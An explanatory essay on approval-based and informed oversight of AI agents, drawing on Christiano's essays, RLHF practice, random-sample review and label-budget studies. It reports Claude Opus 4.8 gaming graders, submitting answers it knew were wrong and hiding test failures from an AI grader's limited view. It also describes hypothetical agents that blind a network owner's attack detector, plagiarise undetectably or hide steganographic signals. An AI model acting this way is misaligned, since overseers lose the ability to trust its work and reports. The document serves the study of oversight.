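# Giving a human overseer more time, more copies and more insight into an AI agent's reasoning

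## Approval as a way of directing an AI agent, and what it asks of the rater

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, until it has finished a task. In approval-based oversight, a person judges the agent's actions directly. This person, called the overseer, rates each proposed action with a number for how good it seems, and the agent's behaviour follows the ratings. When developers use these ratings to train a model, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent, they call them rewards.

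Approval of this kind is only as good as the overseer's understanding of the action. A chatbot's answer to a simple question is easy to rate, but a change to ten thousand lines of code is much harder. The more capable the agent, the more often it will act for reasons that the rater lacks the time and training to follow. This is why researchers have proposed giving the overseer more time, more copies and more insight into the agent's reasoning. These proposals go back to the first detailed description of an agent that runs on approval.

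### Arthur and Hugh

In *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay hosted on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano described an agent directed by approval. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In the essay, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

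Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action, without Hugh actually rating it. Christiano suggested that, given a system that could assign probabilities to English sentences, a programmer could ask it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. When a reader in the LessWrong discussion *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur differed from an upload of Hugh's mind, the reply was that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person. In Christiano's view, even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

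The usual alternative is an agent that pursues a goal. Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* compares the two designs. The approval-directed agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. For the goal-directed agent, the designers write down a utility function U, a formula that scores how well things turn out, and the agent picks the action it expects to make U largest. Both agents maximise something, but they differ in whose foresight determines the choice. The goal-directed agent traces the consequences of an action as far as it can, and may choose one that no human would have approved. For the approval-directed agent, a consequence affects V(*a*) only if the operator, on reflection, would notice it and care.

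Christiano's main argument for directing an agent by approval is that designers' mistakes do less harm, which he called failing gracefully. If the overseer, Hugh, feels apathetic and rates proposals superficially, the agent does lackadaisical work, somebody notices, and Hugh fixes it. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, because correction would interfere with that goal and the agent therefore has a reason to hide the problem. Christiano also argued that approval avoids lock-in. The designers of a goal-directed agent must commit in advance to a goal, and perhaps to a theory of rational choice and a set of starting beliefs. The approval-directed agent, Arthur, handles an unforeseen situation by doing what Hugh would approve of there. Arthur can even change its own reasoning methods, or its overseer, if Hugh would rate that change highly.

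The argument about graceful failure works better for careless errors than for systematic ones. Christiano conceded that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. He proposed that Arthur also choose its internal steps, such as which calculation to run next, by Hugh's approval, so that no part of the agent would be searching for Hugh's mistakes. He thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed parts inside it.

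### The limit set by the weaker party

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would look good to Hugh, so the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of the two is less able.

In Christiano's chess example, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when a good chess program would choose better ones. Suppose Arthur finds that giving up a knight wins by force fifteen moves later, but Hugh, an average player, would see only a lost knight even after some thought. Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate the sacrifice low and plays a duller move instead. This isn't dangerous, but it wastes a good deal of Arthur's ability. Christiano regarded this as a serious problem, though one that people could fix by trial and error.

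Using such an agent has two advantages for Hugh over playing the game himself. The first is ordinary automation. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without being present. The second is that Arthur can predict the ratings of a Hugh who is a better judge than the real one. This hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for longer than would be worthwhile in practice, and he can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can also advise him, or help him define a better overseer for Arthur's own successor.

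Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, which makes chess look more hopeful. Instead of rating the final move, he might rate each choice about which line of play to examine next. He may be unable to see a win fifteen moves deep but still be able to tell, with enough thought, whether a position deserves another look. Christiano argued that if Arthur makes billions of these choices every second, and the hypothetical Hugh considers each in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh's judgement still limits each small choice, and the argument assumes that many sound small judgements add up to a sound large one. That is a substantial assumption, and much of the later work depends on it.

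### What a rater may lack

Hugh can fall short in several ways, and they call for different help.

The rater may lack time. A competent programmer with two minutes to review a change to a program may approve it because it looks tidy, even though she would find the bug if she had an afternoon. The remedy is longer deliberation, which can be real or, as in Arthur's case, predicted.

Hugh, the overseer, may lack knowledge. A year of thinking about a drug trial is of limited use to someone who knows no pharmacology, and one person can learn and keep in mind only so much. To address this, the proposals use copies, which are many instances of a person's simulated judgement or of an AI model. Each copy takes part of the question and reports back. In the purest version, called HCH, a person can put questions to copies of himself, who can do the same in turn. Copies of Hugh start out with exactly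 what Hugh knows, so they help by dividing up the studying. Copies of the agent's own model can bring expertise that Hugh never had, but he then has to decide how far to trust them.

The rater may also be unable to see the agent's reasons, which can affect how an action should be rated. In Christiano's bridge example, the agent, Arthur, must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that Hugh, the rater, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving is the best action with probability 0.99, so its expected rating is 0.99, against 0.01 for staying put. Arthur therefore drives, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a little time.

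Hugh can repair this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. Suppose he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse, and 0.999 to waiting, whether or not the bridge would have held. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now less than the rating for waiting, so Arthur waits. Hugh can instead reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur knew to be safe, and mark down a gamble even when it succeeds. But if he sees only that the car reached the far bank, he cannot tell whether Arthur was careful or lucky. Both repairs are easier, as Christiano remarks, if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why, and which possibilities it is considering.

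The remedy for this last problem is explanation. Christiano briefly sketched some ways to help the overseer, Hugh, understand the thoughts of the agent, Arthur. Hugh could be given enough time and resources to understand them, or different instances of Hugh could communicate to keep track of them as they evolve. Arthur's thoughts could also be kept comprehensible from the start, by approving only internal changes that someone can make comprehensible. These approaches all aim at what researchers call informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything the agent knew that bears on how good the action is.

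The remedies overlap, since enough time would let Hugh learn pharmacology, and a copy that reads Arthur's working provides a kind of explanation. But more of one does not reliably make up for the lack of another. An overseer with unlimited time and a complete textbook, for example, may still not know why the agent acted as it did.

### Ratings in present practice

In ordinary practice, the closest equivalent to Hugh is a paid worker who compares a language model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these workers say which of several outputs they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then train the language model by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model compares the outputs using a set of written principles.

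The reward model plays roughly the same role as Arthur's estimate of Hugh's approval. However, RLHF uses the ratings to train the agent, while Arthur only consults a prediction before acting. More importantly here, a reward model predicts what raters chose under working conditions rather than what they would have chosen after thinking at length.

In 2025 Google DeepMind defined the project of closing that gap, which it calls amplified oversight. The aim is for human feedback on a superhuman AI system's output to be as good as the same human could give if they understood all of the reasons the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. The first condition covers insight into the agent's reasons and also supplies much of the missing knowledge, because those reasons include whatever the system knew and acted on. The second takes Christiano's "considered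 it at length" to its limit.

The judgment of a perfectly informed, endlessly reflective human is a standard that nobody can consult in practice. DeepMind's researchers expect raters to get most of their help in approaching it from AI. They give the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI system, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines defeat what the client wanted.

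Some developers already leave much of the rating to AI models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for tasks whose results no simple program can check. It replaced the conventional reward model, which needs many human labels, with a generative reward model, a language model that assesses outputs guided by rubrics, or lists of criteria. The same model does the tasks and judges them, and DeepSeek trains both skills together. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is very robust and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. In Christiano's terms, Arthur rates Arthur, and Hugh supplies a few examples. This nearly eliminates the shortage of rating time, but the same misunderstanding in the model can now affect both its work and its rating of that work.

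Other researchers have a model do most of the rating but tie its ratings to human judgement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each research question and another scores reports against it. Training rewards a rubric for ranking the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The reward also depends on an AI judge's opinion of the rubric, but only the ranking test rests directly on human comparisons. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a generative reward model using critiques from people. Its training procedure never evaluates a rubric on an assessment that the rubric helped to revise, which is a sensible precaution when models are involved in so many of the steps.

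Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still pays people to choose which outputs they prefer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, and its July card for Claude Opus 5 both list preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 also includes preference data used during reinforcement learning. These disclosures don't establish how much weight the human choices carry.

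AI help is easier to see in Anthropic's reviews of what a model did during training. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarised them and evaluated every summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. They probably could not have done this review without AI help. At one minute each, 300,000 transcripts would take a person 5,000 hours to read, and Anthropic says its whole alignment assessment of the model took somewhat over a hundred hours of expert time.

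The review found that in about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to please a grader in ways that conflicted with the purpose of the task. In some of these episodes, it submitted an answer it had already worked out was wrong. Anthropic also reports a case from internal use where an AI grader, which saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the record, kept sending the model back to work because tests were failing. The model concluded that the grader was mistaken, stopped writing the word "failed", and tried to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, and found less unwanted behaviour overall than in previous models.

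The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected to the increasing automation of evaluation in that model's system card. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues more specifically that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also warns that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's own analysis of Opus 4.8's internals suggests that some of its reasoning about graders was unwritten.

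## Why a more capable overseer can still misjudge an action

Christiano argued that an overseer can fail to recognise a bad action even if it is more intelligent than the agent, has more computing power and sees all of the same inputs. While working out what to do, the agent may come across a fact that the overseer never encounters, and that fact may be what makes the action bad. Christiano called the difficulty of closing this gap in knowledge the informed oversight problem.

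### The case for a better overseer, and its flaw

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* states the problem formally, with a strong agent B overseeing a weak agent A. Because B is stronger, the difficulty can't simply be that the overseer isn't clever enough.

Agent A receives an input *x*, such as a request for a painting, and produces an output *y*, the painting. The true value of the painting is U(*x*, *y*), a number that reflects everything the overseer cares about and that nobody can measure directly. The overseer, B, examines *x* and *y* and returns B(*x*, *y*), its best estimate of that value. That estimate is A's reward, so training pushes A towards outputs that B rates highly.

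Suppose A compares two paintings and picks the one it expects B to rate higher because B will believe it is better. If B knows everything A knows about the two paintings, A has no reason to think B has ranked them wrongly. A therefore makes the choice the overseer wanted, the same one it would have made if it had been trying to maximise U.

B doesn't have to be right every time for this to work. Its estimate only has to be efficient relative to A, which means that A cannot predict in which direction B will be wrong. Written out, the condition is

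E[B(*x*, *y*)] = E[U(*x*, *y*)] for every output *y* that A could choose,

where E stands for the average that A expects, given all it knows. Since the two sides are equal for every *y*, the same *y* makes both of them largest. B could overrate one painting by a wide margin and underrate the next, and A's incentives would still be sound, as long as A couldn't tell which was which.

The argument's weak step is the assumption that a more able overseer knows everything the agent knows. B's ability determines what it could work out, given time and a place to start. A reaches *y* by reading certain documents, running certain calculations and following certain leads, and it learns things along the way, whereas B starts from *y*. B might confirm any one of A's facts within minutes if somebody pointed to it, but there may be far too many places to look. The argument requires B to know everything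 A knows that bears on the value of *y*, and greater general ability doesn't guarantee that.

A also has knowledge from its training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers over a vast number of examples and keeps the changes that lead to better-rated outputs. Through this process, A learns regularities in the world that help it. In an online discussion with Christiano, a reader suggested letting B study the same training data. Christiano agreed that this gives some reason for hope, but he pointed out that nobody can guarantee that B's way of studying the data will extract everything A's training did.

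B needs to understand what A knows, but not every detail of how A works. Christiano's example was linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Fitting the line by computer is a lot easier than choosing its slope by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The missing knowledge is also more factual than moral. When another reader suggested that an AI with a decent person's moral judgement would be good enough, Christiano replied that the hard part is factual, including questions such as whether people really understand their situation and have adequate control of it.

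### Plagiarism

Christiano first illustrated the problem with an example about original art. Suppose B wants original art, and a copied painting is worth 0 to it. A has studied a library of ten million pictures, and it copies the composition of an obscure one but changes the colours and the figures.

A needed only one picture to borrow a composition. To discover the borrowing from the finished painting alone, B would have to compare it with every picture in the library, which would take 19 years without a break at a minute per picture. Software can find near-duplicates quickly, but a borrowed composition is much harder to search for. B may therefore miss the borrowing even if B is a better painter and critic than A.

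If nine out of ten paintings that look like this one are original, B's reasonable estimate of its value, given the evidence B has, is 0.9. A knows that the painting is a copy, so A expects a rating of 0.9 for something worth 0. Because A can predict the direction of B's error, the condition for sound incentives fails. Training will then reward A for copying whenever copying is easier than inventing.

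How hard this is to fix depends on where A keeps the information. If A looks up pictures in an external memory, B can check which ones it consulted. B may be able to do the same if A uses attention, a mechanism by which a neural network draws on some parts of its input more than others. But if A learned from the pictures during training, traces of them are spread across millions or billions of internal numbers, and B has no record of which pictures A used. Christiano thought recovering the information in this case would take new techniques. He was also unsure whether any general solution exists, since delegation may have inherent limits.

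Chatbot users face a mild version of the same difficulty. When a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the user can give the answer a thumbs-up without seeing any of the pages the model read. A page that contradicts the answer affects the rating only if the model mentions it or the user finds it.

### The bridge, with the knowledge reversed

In Christiano's bridge example, Arthur gives a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. The knowledge gap is reversed in this example, since the overseer knows more than Arthur. The example helps show how much careful rating can achieve and where it stops helping.

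Let *p* be Arthur's estimate of the chance of collapse. Under all-or-nothing ratings, the expected rating is 1 − *p* for crossing and *p* for waiting, so Arthur crosses whenever *p* is below one half. Even at a 40% chance of collapse, the expected rating is 0.6 for crossing and 0.4 for waiting.

Graded ratings move this threshold. Suppose Hugh always rates waiting *w*, while a safe crossing still gets 1 and a collapse 0. Arthur then crosses only when 1 − *p* is greater than *w*. With *w* = 0.999, he crosses only if the risk of collapse is below one in a thousand. Hugh can set *w* by asking how bad a collapse would be compared with a short delay.

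To give graded ratings, Hugh needs to know only the stakes and what happened to the car. For the other repair, marking down a gamble even when it succeeds, he must also know what Arthur knew. In his Arbital essay, Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both. In high-stakes settings, Christiano also wanted Hugh to make Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. With this habit, Arthur will also ask when he mistakenly thinks he knows.

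Now suppose Arthur has the better information. Hugh has an inspection report that puts the risk at one in ten thousand. While planning the route, Arthur finds a recent photograph of a crack in one of the supports, and his estimate rises to one in a hundred. Hugh doesn't see the photograph before he rates the proposal, which he does before the car moves. On the same graded scale, he gives crossing 0.9999 and waiting 0.999. Arthur predicts both ratings correctly and crosses. Given what Arthur knows, crossing was worth only 0.99 on Hugh's scale, so he should have waited.

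Hugh judged the stakes correctly, and he may be a far better engineer than Arthur. But he needed to see the photograph, or to know that Arthur had seen it. A more finely graded scale or another week of thinking about the inspection report would not have helped him.

### Puzzles that are easy to set and hard to check

Arbital describes some artificial cases in which B could not succeed even by searching harder, because an answer is easy to produce but hard to check.

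One case uses Sudoku. Agent A has to fill in part of a puzzle, and its partial answer is valuable if it fits some solution to the whole puzzle. A finds a complete solution and hands over part of it. B, the overseer, can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions mostly differ from A's, so they don't tell it whether A's entries can be completed. (The example requires a puzzle with many solutions, on a grid much larger than the newspaper kind, which a computer would finish at once.)

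In another case, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no steganographic messages, which are messages hidden in an image by tiny changes to its pixels. If the overseer cannot tell a clean picture from a doctored one, it has to give both the same score, so it must either reward doctored pictures or withhold the reward from clean ones.

The cleanest version replaces the picture with a string of bits and uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, a common example, turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and always gives the same output for the same input. The function is labelled O, for oracle, because A and B can both give it inputs but cannot work backwards from its outputs.

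Suppose a string *y* has value 0 if it equals O(111*x*) for some short string *x*, and value 1 otherwise. A chooses *x*, and 111*x* means three ones followed by *x*. The intended strategy for A is to flip a coin 256 times and hand over the result. If short means 100 bits, about 10^30 of the roughly 10^77 possible strings have value 0, so an honest A would produce one by accident about once in 10^47 tries.

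A can also cheat by choosing an *x*, computing O(111*x*) in a fraction of a second and handing over the result. This string has value 0, but it looks just as random as the coin flips. A knows how it made the string, but B can only be sure by trying every possible *x* and checking whether the output matches. At a trillion tries a second, this would take about 40 billion years. If B were a million times faster, it would still need 40,000 years.

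The example also works without the three ones. The forbidden inputs could instead have the form *zxx*, a short prefix *z* followed by a short block *x* written twice. An agent that picks *z* and *x* and submits O(*zxx*) passes every practical test, because O hides the repetition, but the answer still has value 0. In each variant, B gives full marks to both the honest string and the forbidden one. The ratings don't push A towards cheating, but they wouldn't discourage it if A had another reason to cheat, such as using a forbidden string to signal to another program that knows the pattern.

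These puzzles differ in whether A can prove that a good output is good, which matters a great deal for possible remedies. In the Sudoku case, A can prove this by showing the complete solution, and B can refuse to pay without it. The same works in a reversed form of the oracle puzzle, where strings of the form O(111*x*) are valuable and A can prove its claim by revealing *x*. With the cat pictures and the forbidden strings, a short proof exists only when the output is bad. A commenter on the Arbital entry makes this distinction and asks how the overseer could get the agent to produce arguments against its own output. Rewarding the agent for informative disclosures seems promising, but if the agent also chooses the action, it will choose actions that give it a lot to disclose.

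For the forbidden strings, B could demand that A generate its string by a provably random method. According to Arbital, this doesn't appear to generalise to very different problems. A broader remedy is to show B A's thoughts as well as its output, but then B has to know something about how A's mind works.

### Refusing whatever the overseer does not understand

The reader who discussed the problem with Christiano proposed a simpler approach, in which the overseer gives a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't understand. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but the developers could strengthen the overseer later.

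Christiano objected that an overseer who approves only actions they understand will reject too many useful ones. Suppose that some action X reliably leads to good results, but discovering why is very hard. Such an overseer could never approve X, yet people depend on many actions like it. Doctors, for example, have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete account of how they work. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do.

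This matters to Christiano because he wants safe methods to be competitive, so that systems built with them are about as capable as those built without them. A developer who rewards results without asking for reasons gets the benefit of X, so a developer who refuses actions that the overseer can't understand falls behind. Strengthening the overseer may not close this gap, because by the time it understands X, the agent may have discovered another action, Y, whose reasons are even harder to understand.

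The rule is also difficult to state. Every real action has some consequences the overseer understands and many it doesn't, and the overseer can't rule out consequences it has never thought of. The reader tried to get around this by having the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions normally understand why those decisions work. An overseer that receives a finished idea from the agent lacks that understanding, even if it pretends the idea was its own.

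Refusal also fails to stop bad actions that look familiar. Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a harmful goal and also look good to the overseer, then gives each plan an ordinary explanation so that nothing about it seems confusing. The first reader thought training would remove this agent, because a similar agent that cared more about looking good and less about the harmful goal would earn higher ratings. The reply was that training doesn't guarantee this in practice, since it often produces an agent that isn't the best possible one.

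The overseer could instead accept an action because similar actions have worked before. Christiano thought overseers couldn't do without this kind of reasoning, but it brings back the original problem, because the agent may know why an action that seemed to work was in fact bad. In his later example, an agent defends a computer network, and the owner gives it a high reward whenever it looks as if no attack took place. The agent searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude that nothing happened, such as disabling whatever would have revealed an attack.

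Seeing everything the agent does may not help the owner of the network. She can record every bit that crosses the connection, but she can learn almost nothing from raw bits, and a sequence that looks ordinary can do a lot of damage. She can miss an attack because of a small gap in her understanding, just as she could because of a gap in her observations. Waiting for the results before giving a rating is no safer if the agent can influence which results she sees. Christiano remarked that someone who wants the agent to acquire resources for him could likewise end up only believing that he has them.

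The reader objected that people run this risk without any AI. A network administrator with an imperfect detector might try several defences, find by chance one that makes the detector report "no attack", and then use it everywhere. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the danger is one of degree. An administrator who tries a dozen defences is unlikely to blind her detector by accident, but a training process that tries millions of variants and keeps whatever scores best is much more likely to do so. Christiano had already acknowledged that a person who runs a very powerful search faces the same danger.

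Under the strict rule, the overseer rejects some useful actions, while under the lenient one it may approve actions that only look useful. How much is lost under the strict rule probably varies a good deal by task. An agent doing routine office work may seldom need to take an action its overseer can't understand, but in drug discovery such actions may be the main reason for using the agent. Christiano's preferred solution is to amplify the overseer until it knows whatever the agent knows, so that it can approve X for good reasons.

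### Checking at random and punishing heavily

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way to discourage forbidden actions that the overseer will almost never detect. The overseer examines each output using a piece of advice, which is a hint that exposes a forbidden action if it happens to be the right hint. When the overseer catches the agent, the penalty is larger the less likely detection was.

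Rare checks can deter a forbidden action if the penalty is large enough, as with ticket inspections on a train. If the action gains the agent *g* and the overseer detects it with probability *q*, the agent loses on average once the penalty exceeds *g*/*q*. In the plagiarism example, B could receive as advice one picture drawn at random from the library of ten million and compare it with A's painting. If an honest painting would earn 0.7 and a copied one earns 0.9, copying gains 0.2. The chance of drawing the picture A copied is one in ten million, so the penalty must exceed 2 million. An honest agent never incurs it, and B makes only one comparison per painting.

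The scheme depends on strong assumptions. Saunders requires a set of advice that always contains at least one piece that can expose the concealment. A library of pictures meets this requirement if it contains the copied work and B can recognise the borrowing when it sees the two pictures side by side. It is hard to say what the equivalent library would contain for an agent that defends a network. The overseer must also estimate the probability of detection, which Saunders lists among the problems to solve before the idea can cover more general cases.

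Saunders also assumes that the agent correctly models the altered rewards, which is a demanding condition for an agent that learns by trial and error. If A copied a million paintings, it would have only about a one in ten chance of being penalized even once, so it would mostly learn from experience that copying is rewarded. It would have to understand the rule in advance. For the forbidden strings, where B would be guessing a 100-bit *x*, the penalty would have to be about 10^30 times the gain, and no realistic amount of training would include a case where it was applied. False alarms are also a problem, because an honest agent that B wrongly accused would receive the same enormous penalty.

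### Whether models that game their graders show this problem

If a grader would have judged an action correctly after reading the whole record with enough time, its mistake is a simpler problem than the failure of informed oversight that Christiano described, and a simpler fix will work. This test is useful for the behaviour that Anthropic reported in Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, which can look like such a failure because the model had information that its grader lacked.

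The model that tried to push failed tests out of its grader's view exploited a limit on how much of the record the grader could see. The failures themselves were not hard to understand, so a longer window, or a separate program that reports the test results directly, would have defeated the attempt. Similarly, when a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, a reviewer can see the change by comparing the old test with the new one.

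The episodes in which Opus 4.8 submitted an answer it had already found to be wrong come closer to Christiano's problem. A grader that judges only the finished answer can miss what the model discovered while producing it, just as B misses the source of the painting. But in these episodes the model had written down that the answer was wrong, and the reviewers found this by reading summaries and transcripts. It is much easier to give an overseer that text than to give it knowledge buried in a model's internal numbers. Anthropic also found that some of the model's reasoning about graders was probably unwritten, which is more worrying because a grader can't get at that reasoning by reading more text.

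These cases show that models will take advantage of what a grader can't see, but most of them involve a simpler fault than the informed oversight problem. They are weak evidence about how common the harder fault is, because reviewers found these episodes through evidence they could understand. If an agent learned from its training that a certain kind of output was worse than it looked, and produced it without writing down why, the record would contain a good rating and no reason for a reviewer to investigate further.

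## Giving the overseer more time

The simplest way to help a hurried rater is to give them more time, but an agent that acts every few seconds can't wait a day for each rating, and nobody could pay for that many days of work. Christiano's solution was to give a small random share of the actions a long review and have a model predict the results of that review for the rest.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

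Christiano described the method in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay about systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. People often say that such a system has a human "in the loop", who tells it what to do, or "on the loop", who watches and can override it. Christiano's system consults a human with only a very small probability. The rest of the time, it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

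Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If the coin comes up heads, a human receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted. Otherwise, no human reviews the case. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of the feedback the human would eventually give if the coin came up heads.

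Suppose the system buys any asset that it predicts will be worth more tomorrow than today. This rule will sometimes lead to bad purchases, because a government may freeze the asset, or the purchase may be illegal or unethical. A reviewer with eight hours could discover these problems. If the system has learned what such reviewers object to, it can turn down the purchase in a fraction of a second, without a reviewer seeing it.

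Reviewing only a sample of actions greatly reduces the work. If an agent takes a million actions and each needs eight hours of review, reviewing them all takes 8 million hours, or a year's work for about 4,000 people. Reviewing one action in a thousand takes 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. Christiano's 0.001% would mean ten reviews, or two weeks' work for one person. Because the feedback can arrive late, a whole committee could also do the reviewing, and Christiano even mentions a democracy.

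He gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. First, a person who steps in once a century will have forgotten what to do, though one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the predictor needs examples. A sophisticated AI might need very few, since anyone who has heard "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult the human regularly.

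The selection has to be random, and the agent must not be able to predict it. If reviewers only looked at actions taken on Monday mornings, an agent could learn to behave well only then. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the overseer choose which cases to label after the system has made its decision. As long as the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell the cases that people will rate from those they won't, so good behaviour on the rated cases is evidence about the others. Christiano presents this as a stricter version of ordinary practice, in which developers keep collecting training data after they release a system. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, draws the same connection for a related design, an AI that only answers questions.

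This guarantee is weak for rare faults. If 100 of the million actions are disastrous, reviewing one action in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Developers can review high-stakes actions more often and give those ratings less weight in training, so that the average stays correct. But they then need to recognise high-stakes actions in advance, and the agent may know about a danger that they don't.

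A late review also can't prevent the action it examines. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) separates control, which aims to prevent failures beforehand or as they happen, from oversight, which often detects and remedies them later or creates incentives to avoid them. In Christiano's scheme, the real review is oversight in this sense, and stopping a bad action in time depends entirely on the predictor's estimate of the rating.

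Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the human would also have made. A weak predictor will miss things a human would catch, but it may still do better than a human who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. He suggested testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and comparing how well the AI and a hurried human each predicted the outcome of that deliberation.

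### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tested whether algorithms could predict people's slow judgements. One use they had in mind was predicting approval. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes the action that would receive the highest approval after slow judgement.

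The team collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged which of two quantities was larger, such as the weight of a blue whale in kilograms or 50,000. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute, then again during another three minutes. In the other task, they judged whether political statements were true, and could use a search engine and take up to eight minutes in total.

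Extra time made the answers more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People who were unsure at first often became more confident in one direction or the other, while those who started out confident were less likely to change their minds.

The algorithms had to predict each person's final probability. In the hardest version, the researchers kept the slow judgements for only about 3% of the training examples, to imitate a project that can collect very few. On the estimation task, a program that always guessed 50% had a root-mean-square error of about 37 percentage points, while the best algorithm had an error of about 33. On the political statements, the best algorithm reduced the error from 37 points to about 36.

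A program that had the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence did worse than one that always guessed 50%. People are often unsure or wrong, so a model of an overseer's judgement has to learn the overseer's doubts and mistakes as well as the facts. If the model learns them well, the agent will act on the overseer's mistakes.

These results are weak evidence about current systems. Evans and colleagues reported that their dataset had serious limitations, and their algorithms had almost no knowledge of the world. A current language model would probably do much better, but it would still need a better test, because a few minutes of thought changed the answers too little to show what hours of research might do. The researchers recommended tasks that need more research, where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

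### Few careful ratings or many quick ones

A thousand eight-hour reviews take 8,000 hours, which is also enough time to spend 29 seconds on each of the million actions. The better use of that time depends on how much a rater can see in 29 seconds and how many examples a model needs.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that most of the difficulty of oversight lies in choices like this. The paper focuses on cases where people would understand any single action if they investigated it for long enough, but can't investigate every action that thoroughly. Shlegeris considers these cases more central than the one people often imagine, in which no human could ever understand the AI's actions. A project has to set a budget for each action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can find. Better methods improve the oversight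 possible within a given budget.

He accepts that more money may not always be enough, because overseeing some actions might cost more than the whole project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. He thinks such a model could very plausibly get a dangerous action past an ordinary review, but it seems implausible to him that nobody would recognise the danger if the project spent its entire budget on checking that action.

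This argument is strongest when the evidence is available and the overseer lacks only the time to review it, as with a long change to a program. It is weaker for knowledge that an agent absorbs in training and never writes down, since nobody knows how much work it would take to recover. Shlegeris also distinguishes low throughput, when the budget covers too few ratings, from high latency, when the ratings come too late. Random sampling helps with throughput, but it doesn't shorten an eight-hour wait for a reviewer before an agent can take a dangerous step. Late ratings also make it harder to train a model while it is in use.

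Shlegeris asked for research on the trade-off between the number of ratings and their quality, and suggested that developers of very capable models might do best with far fewer, far more expensive ratings. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on tasks with yes-or-no answers. They used the datasets' correct answers as careful labels, at an imaginary price of $1 each, and a small language model's less accurate answers as cheap labels, at 10 cents each. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the careful ones.

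The best mix of cheap and careful labels depended on the budget. With $65, buying only cheap labels was best and gave 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With $257, the best mix was about nine cheap labels for every careful one, which split the money roughly in half and gave 77%. With $1,025, nearly all the money went on careful labels, for 82%, and with $4,097 all of it did, for 87%. Cheap labels help at first because they are right more often than not. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, spending another dollar on careful labels improves accuracy more.

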